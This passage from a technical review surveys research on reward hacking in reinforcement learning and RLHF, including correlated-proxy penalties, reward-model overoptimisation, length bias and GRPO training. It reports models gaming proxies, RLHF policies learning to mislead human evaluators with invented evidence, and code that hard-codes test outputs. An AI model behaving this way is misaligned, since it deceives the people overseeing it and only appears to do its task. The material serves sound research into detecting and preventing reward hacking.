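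If the reward wrongly gives a mid-field finish 0 points, the average drops to 0.2. The push towards winning rises to 0.02 × 9.8 = 0.20, and the push towards finishing mid-field becomes slightly negative. Learning therefore moves towards winning faster than it would under the correct reward. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre behaviour can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, so errors like this can greatly shorten training.

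Their proofs assume a simple type of policy, exact gradients and a single starting situation. The result about rare behaviours also applies only to limited amounts of training. For it to hold over a longer run, the behaviour must be exponentially rarer at the start. A boat that almost never circles at first could still learn to do so in a long enough run, so the result is compatible with the late, abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues saw.

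Sometimes the score is the goal, so there is no gap between them. In Schulman and colleagues' Atari comparison, the aim was a high score. By that standard, the circling CoastRunners boat would have been a success. Whether a policy is hacking its reward depends on what the designers wanted, which cannot be determined from the reward formula or the curve.

### Limiting which situations the policy visits

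The theory of correlated proxies suggests a remedy. If the proxy is reliable where the base policy goes, training should penalise the policy for going elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference with the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). For each situation and action, square the new policy's frequency, divide by the base policy's frequency, add up the results and subtract 1. They then maximise

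training return − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

In the boat example, σ is 5.03 and r is 0.67 when the early policy is the base policy. The early, middle and late policies have penalised scores of 5.9, 6.9 and 3.6, so the penalised objective favours the middle policy, which also has the highest intended value. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that whenever a policy's penalised score exceeds the base policy's, its true reward is also higher. For the middle policy, their formula gives a minimum gain of 1.5 points, and the actual gain is 2.

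The limit applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. In the glucose task, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy. Each action looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. PPO's clip and the usual KL penalties compare only action probabilities, so they can fail to penalise this drift.

In practice, nobody can count how often a policy visits every situation, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained an extra network to tell the two policies' data apart and used it to estimate the divergence. They ran PPO on the adjusted reward and called the method ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization). The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best version of each type of limit for each task. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

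| Task | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on visited situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting the situations a policy visits worked better than limiting its actions in all four tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only about 20 per cent. One likely reason is that a much better policy has to do things the base policy rarely does, and the penalty discourages those too.

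The results also depend on choosing the right version and strength of the penalty. One version, which had a median of −1.34 in traffic, varied by 22.6 between seeds, so at least one run probably still hacked the reward. For each type of limit, Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength with the best true reward, which an engineer with only the proxy could not identify. The table therefore shows better results than a typical first attempt would deliver.

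### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this problem with ORPO in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and propose an alternative called *max-min* optimisation. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. For each candidate policy, they find which of these rewards gives it the lowest return, and they use PPO to maximise the policy's return under that reward. They choose the correlation setting using the worst-case return, so they do not need the true reward.

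The next table compares the two methods. In the worst-case columns, the reference policy scores zero, and −1 means one standard deviation worse per step on average. The traffic rewards are on a different scale from those in the previous table, and the true rewards for glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
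|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min greatly improved the worst case in three tasks and slightly improved it in the fourth, but it earned a lower true reward than ORPO in the traffic and tomato tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO fell below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition, although their earlier test had shown an improvement. Max-min stayed above the reference policy in all four tasks.

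All the worst-case figures for max-min are still negative, so there is a reward that fits the assumed correlation and under which the trained policy does worse than the reference policy. The method greatly reduced the possible loss but did not rule out reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues did get positive worst cases (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task) by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same quantities as the proxy. The worst cases became negative again when they let the true reward include quantities missing from the proxy, such as political cost. Assuming that the quantities are the same is a considerable weakness, because proxies often fail by leaving some out.

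The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. In traffic, max-min's true reward was −750 at a correlation of 0.3 and −733 at 0.4, both better than the reference policy's −1,004. At 0.2 and 0.6, it was worse than −1,300. In the tomato task, settings from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the reference policy's 5.96, but the other four settings produced rewards of about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, which fits these results but does little to prevent a bad choice on a new task.

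### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another idea is to trust a reward less when there is disagreement about it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained five estimators of each action's value and simulated three human annotators who rated the rewards. The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a penalty that grows with disagreement among the estimators and among the annotators. An action with an estimated value of 8 and a penalty of 4 scores 8 / (1 + 4) = 1.6.

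The main test was a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and several traps that gave misleading rewards. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard value-learning algorithm visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's method visited them 274 times, 94 per cent fewer. The average reward was 165.87 with the standard algorithm and 1.23 with Singha's method. Some fall was intended, because the high figure came from the traps. But 1.23 is far below the 10 points for reaching the goal, so the policy may have learned to avoid traps without learning to do the task.

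Singha's comparison of true returns supports the same conclusion. The true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, although the averages it gives for them (9.1 and −4.0) differ by 13.1.

The simulated annotators make the test easier than a real application. Singha programmed one of them to give highly variable ratings specifically to the traps, so the method could locate the traps from the annotators' disagreement. Without that disagreement, average trap visits in a smaller grid rose from about 0 to 4, compared with 16 for the standard algorithm. Real annotators might all make the same mistake about a trap, and the method could not then detect it from their ratings.

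Singha also applied the method to Walker2d, where standard PPO reached returns of about 350 and the discounted version stayed near 110. Singha interprets 110 as stable walking and the higher returns as a sign of exploitation. That is hard to accept unless the returns were rescaled, because a robot that stood still for a full rollout would get about 1,000 points, and the PPO policies that Engstrom and colleagues trained averaged around 3,000. A return of 110 more likely means that the robot fell over early.

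### Rejecting individual experiences

Opryshko and colleagues apply their update-level definition directly. When a new experience has a surprising reward, their program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using what it has learned about rewards so far, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

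The method needs a starting set of experiences without reward hacking. For the robot tasks, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the flaw. For the grid worlds, the researchers had to build safe versions with the flaw removed, which requires knowing what the flaw is. In the tomato task, they also gave the program a model of the world in which the illusion of watered tomatoes did not occur.

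Opryshko and colleagues tested the idea only with algorithms that store past experience and reuse it for a long time. PPO discards its data after each iteration, so an engineer would have to adapt the method, probably by accepting or rejecting whole batches. Each check would then require extra training and test rollouts, and PPO already needs a lot of data.

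## Training against a learned model of human preference

There is no formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so language model developers often train a reward model on human comparisons and use its score as PPO's reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learned reward is still a proxy, and because it depends on millions or billions of parameters, nobody can find its errors by reading a formula. The reward model may also be less accurate on PPO's responses, which can soon become quite different from the earlier policies' responses it was trained on.

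### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes three steps that much later work follows. The researchers started with a language model they had trained to imitate good summaries of Reddit posts. They collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and asked people to pick the better of two. They then trained a reward model on those comparisons and used PPO to train the policy against the reward model's score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes essentially this pipeline in 2026.

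The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next token. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. As Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*,

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

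where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people actually made. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if people did prefer the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Zero on the reward curve therefore has no fixed meaning, and the heights of curves from different reward models are not comparable.

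### Four networks and a penalty

PPO training now involves four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*). Zheng and colleagues started the policy and the reference policy as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the critic as a copy of the reward model. PPO then changes only the policy and the critic.

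To discourage drift from the reference policy, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = score − η · ln( π(response) / π_ref(response) ).

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. *REBEL* (2024) uses η = 0.05 in its summarisation experiments. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −80 under the current policy and −100 under the reference. The logarithm of the ratio is 20, so the penalty is 1.0, which reduces a score of 2.0 to a reward of 1.0. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference.

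Many programs apply the penalty token by token, so the tokens before the last no longer have a reward of zero.

This penalty is separate from PPO's clip, and *REBEL* lists both among its PPO settings, with a clip range of 0.2. The clip limits only how fast the policy changes, while the penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten updates of 0.02 nats in the same direction take the policy about 10² × 0.02 = 2 nats from the starting model, even though no single update is unusually large.

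Anyone plotting a reward curve should therefore say whether it includes the penalty. Suppose η is 0.05, and the average score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 20 nats. The penalised reward is still 1.0. If the KL divergence then falls to 10 nats while the score stays at 2.0, the penalised reward rises to 1.5.

### A gold model in place of people

To find out whether a rising score means better responses, researchers need a trusted measure of quality at many points in training. Asking people each time is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a large reward model as the ground truth.

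This gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10 per cent of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, while also tracking the policy's gold score. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

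The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Larger proxy models gave a higher peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

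These models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the exact figures are dated, but the pattern still recurs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a reward based on a list of grading criteria. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72 per cent.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold scores of their PPO runs well:

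gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

The peak follows from setting the derivative to zero:

α − β · ln d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this into the formula gives a gold reward of β · d at the peak. The gain falls to zero when α = β · ln d, or d = exp(α/β). This is always e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

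With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. It would therefore more than double between 20 and 100 nats, while the gold reward in this example falls by more than half. The gold reward's peak is broad, however. From 5 to 50 nats, the policy has at least about 85 per cent of the maximum gain, so an engineer who stops somewhat early or late loses little.

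As the proxy model got larger, α hardly changed but β shrank. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from 20 to 106 nats and the gold reward there rises from 1.8 to 3.1, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much longer training.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several, and it cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found that it fitted well for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, which again rose and then fell as d increased. A simple quadratic in d had a similar error, however, so their data do not favour the formula over that alternative.

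### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, and found that it worked much like early stopping. With the penalty, the policy settled at a smaller distance from the starting policy, but at any given distance the gold reward was about the same with or without it. The proxy score at that distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider.

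In the example, using a penalty to hold the policy at 20 nats and ending the run there both preserve the best result. The penalty cannot raise the peak above 1.8. It also has to be the right strength, and the proxy's curve does not show where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. They also noted that PPO's own limit on each update slows the drift from the starting policy, and that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

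Zheng and colleagues viewed the penalty more favourably, finding that with η = 0.05 it was critical to keeping PPO stable over long runs. The two findings can be reconciled because Gao and colleagues asked whether the penalty improves the policy at a given distance, while Zheng and colleagues asked whether training breaks down. A penalty that only prevents the policy from going too far could still determine whether the resulting model is usable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise reports that tuning the penalty improved PPO's gold score, although a method that also retrained the reward model during the run did better.

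### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the reward model alone cannot explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to be positive. Each extra proxy point raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score still rises.

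The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy leaves the range of responses the reward model was trained on. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may have learned that longer is better at any length. PPO then lengthens answers well past the point where this helps readers, which Gao and colleagues had seen policies do in other experiments.

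A wrong reward model does not always produce a hump, in which true quality rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks every response correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of several responses does no harm. The paper also describes other possible curves for this kind of selection, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement.

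Comparing the proxy with the gold model can reveal errors in how the proxy reproduces the gold model's scores, but not errors in the human judgements used in real training, which may be wrong when, for instance, a response merely looks correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that different reward models may make similar errors, which would make the artificial set-up differ from training with real people.

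### How much distance the data can support

Preference data is the other obvious lever. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

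√min( ln M, K ).

The proof treats the quality of each response as a random draw from a bell curve. Moving K nats from the reference policy can raise expected quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the reward model is. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and choosing the best of these raises expected quality by only about √(2 ln M) standard deviations. The lower limit applies, so the allowed distance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller distance wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

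Adding data helps slowly because the distance it supports grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the distance and about 1.4 times the gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root is hard to confirm for this proxy, though it fit significantly better than plain ln M for the larger ones.

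These experiments used *best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and *tilting*, which reweights existing responses towards high scores. Neither method trains a policy. Best-of-N with 8,192 responses, the most that Aouad and colleagues drew, corresponds to only about 8 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The rule may well describe how the safe distance grows with data, but nobody can yet use K to set a safety limit in nats for PPO.

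Fresh comparisons can help more than a larger initial set, because they cover the kinds of responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the gold reward at distance d increases by β · d · ln k. In the earlier example, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to about 3.0. They had not tested this, and warned that it must fail for large k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each round.

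### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as people do, but accuracy alone is not enough to predict how training will go. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model whose accuracy after 200 steps was close to its accuracy after a full pass through the data, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

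One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives two responses 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them as correctly as one that gives them 1 and 0, but it provides a much weaker signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues measured this spread with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses the policy is likely to write. They proved that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, even for a perfectly accurate reward model.

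They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several proxy reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard. One proxy ranked every pair exactly as the gold model did, but they had squeezed its scores together until the variance was 0.11. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against a proxy that ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. In the first couple of epochs, some proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner when they trained against a proxy, and could then decline.

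So a steep reward curve may mean only that the reward model spreads its scores widely. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, one public reward model produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every starting policy. It was the least accurate of the four reward models tested on a standard benchmark, and the rise did not lead to a higher gold reward.

Razin and colleagues used GRPO and the related method RLOO instead of PPO. PPO usually rescales advantages within each minibatch, which could partly make up for scores that are close together, so the size of the effect may differ with PPO.

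### A reward curve that people did not agree with

Zheng and colleagues compared PPO's training plots with judgements by people and GPT-4. In their plain version of PPO, the reward rose and the training losses stabilised, as they would in a successful run, but the policy's win rate against its starting model did not rise with the reward. The policy had learned to repeat patterns of response that scored unusually well.

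Three other measurements did change noticeably. Responses got longer, KL divergence from the reference policy rose, and *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each next token. A value of 4 corresponds to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on the policy's own responses suggests that they have become formulaic.

The reward model's mistakes suggest what the policy could exploit. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs on which its scores conflicted most with human preferences. In Chinese, it gave higher scores to much longer responses, often with invented facts. In English, it gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to ones that sounded helpful but were misleading.

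Changes that raised the reward did not reliably improve the policy. For example, when extreme rewards were cut off at a threshold, looser thresholds led to higher final rewards, but people did not judge the resulting policies to be better.

This was a failure of one way of running PPO. Zheng and colleagues had more success with PPO-max, a version that combined several safeguards, including the KL penalty. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, people preferred the PPO-max model's response 62 per cent of the time and the starting model's 5 per cent of the time, with the rest ties. On prompts that tested for helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. Even so, the researchers concluded that the reward score was not a reliable predictor of policy quality.

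### How much of the gain is length

The longer responses that Zheng and colleagues saw are a common result of RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gain comes from length alone.

The average score can rise even if responses of each length score no better than before. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0 on average and answers of about 200 tokens score 1. If the share of long answers goes from 20 to 80 per cent, the average rises by 0.6. To separate the effect of longer responses from improvement at a given length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after PPO within each band.

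They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on how close the response came to a target length. The table shows both experiments on three datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). The win rates are against the starting model, with OpenAI models as judges.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length reward |
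|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in reward came from writing longer answers. The rise on Stack depended less on length, probably because answers were already close to the maximum length when training began. On all three datasets, a reward with no information about quality did about as well as a learned one.

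Length alone does not seem to explain the judges' preferences, though Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been biased towards long answers. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model gave answers averaging 141 tokens, with a win rate of only 48 per cent. The policy trained on length wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56 per cent. Without the KL penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and it won 53 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, which the reference policy would rarely produce, so the policy has to fill the extra space with more descriptive text.

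They traced the bias mainly to the reward models. The WebGPT reward model agreed with human choices 61.5 per cent of the time, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. After they balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation dropped to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. The original model had apparently learned little apart from length. Penalising long answers during PPO did not easily solve the problem, because the reward then failed to rise on two of the three datasets.

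### Wrong answers that people accept

Human judges offer no protection if training makes wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

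The main measurement was the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues trained policies with PPO in three settings. Two used QuALITY, one with a reward model trained on judgements about the same kind of question and the other with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. The third used APPS, which had too little human data to train a reward model, so the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

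| Setting | False positives before PPO | False positives after PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

The paper's summary gives the rises as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, each rate rose by about 60 per cent.

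Evaluators also approved more responses overall, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct responses barely changed. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often.

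Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the QuALITY policy was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, although the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so PPO could improve little except the persuasiveness of the policy's arguments.

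They reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, the full passages for both networks and some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during PPO, along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. But the original paper did not mention this limit, and a developer would normally try to avoid it. The challenge is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the program had cut off roughly a third of the APPS problem descriptions, but they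 did not test how much this mattered.

They do not dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The QuALITY experiments are still good evidence of what PPO can do when the reward cannot distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF, with the relevant text available to both networks, would raise false positives by 24 points.

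## Training language models on checked answers and graded tasks

When a program checks whether an answer is right, a confident tone or an invented quotation does not affect the result. Developers therefore also train language models on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no reward model, but the reward is still a proxy because a checker tests only part of what the designers want.

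### Answer checkers, unit tests and rubrics

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes using correctness as the only reward for mathematics problems, because extra points for correct formatting can hinder exploration.

For factual questions, researchers often use two scores. *Exact match* is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit. It is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both answers. If the reference is "Marie Skłodowska Curie" and the model answers "Marie Curie", exact match is 0 and F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

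Rewards for programming tasks usually come from *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program that stores the expected outputs and returns them passes every test without solving the problem.

Tasks such as writing an essay or giving medical advice have no single right answer. For these, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have another language model score each response against it. This lets developers train models on many more tasks, but it brings back the problem of a biased judge.

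### How GRPO compares answers

Developers often use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to train language models on checked answers. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but has no critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so leaving it out saves a lot of computation.

Each answer's advantage comes from comparing it with a group of answers to the same question:

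Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and the first and last are correct. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are (+1, −1, −1, +1). The update makes the first and last answers more likely.

If all four answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each answer and the standard deviation is also zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages are exactly zero. The same happens if all four answers are wrong. In both cases, the group's loss and gradient are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

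The loss alone does not distinguish a unanimous group from a mixed one, because it starts at zero for both, as PPO's does for every batch. Only the mixed group has a gradient, so logging the share of unanimous groups is more useful.

That share can be large. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the four attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. This is 12.5 per cent at p = 0.5, but 66 per cent at p = 0.9 and 92 per cent at p = 0.02. Training therefore wastes much of its computation on problems that are too easy or too hard.

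*Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If the software computes the reward curve from only those groups, the curve is distorted. With four answers per group, it cannot rise above 75 per cent. For problems of equal difficulty, a rise in the real success rate from 50 to 90 per cent would appear as a rise from 50 to 71 per cent.

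Versions of GRPO also differ in whether they penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. The version in the DeepSeek-V3 report subtracts a KL penalty from the objective, while *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave the penalty out to encourage exploration.

### One try and many tries

The reward curve can mislead even when the checker is perfect. Each rollout earns its own reward, so the average reward is *pass@1*, the chance of solving a problem in a single try. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem that the model solves with probability p per try.

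Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model initially solves each of ten problems 30 per cent of the time. After training, it solves six of them 95 per cent of the time and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 57% |
| 2 | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 60% |

The plotted reward would almost double, even though the trained model could no longer solve four problems that the starting model usually solved within a few tries.

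GRPO can narrow the range of solved problems in this way because hard problems rarely produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers. A problem with a 2 per cent success rate contributes to the gradient in only 8 per cent of groups of four. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same network, and nothing prevents them from reducing the hard problem's success rate to zero.

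Training can also reduce the variety of methods the model uses. Suppose two methods both lead to the right answer, and the model uses the first 40 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. They have the same advantage, but training reinforces the first more because the model uses it more often, as with the mid-field finishes in the boat race. The gap in use widens even though the first method is no better. If only the second method works on some other problem, the model may lose the ability to solve that problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calls the extreme case *strategy collapse*.

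Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers can teach a model new abilities or only make its existing ones more reliable. Verma (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". On the other side, *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO also improved performance on kinds of tasks outside its training data. The model may have learned something general, but using its old skills more reliably would produce the same improvement.

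Part of the disagreement is about what pass@k measures. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. A starting model with a high pass@1,024 may therefore be guessing, in which case losing those successes would not mean losing an ability. But a low pass@16 does not rule out an ability that appears once in a thousand tries. Settling particular cases would require checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

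### Which skill improved

A rise in accuracy also doesn't show what the model got better at. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) analysed search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine and read the results to answer a question. Training with PPO or GRPO had raised the agents' exact-match accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

Selvendran had the trained model and its untrained version produce each rollout together, with four roles divided between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the queries, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tested all 16 ways of dividing the roles to calculate each role's *Shapley value*, its average contribution over every order in which the trained model could take over the roles.

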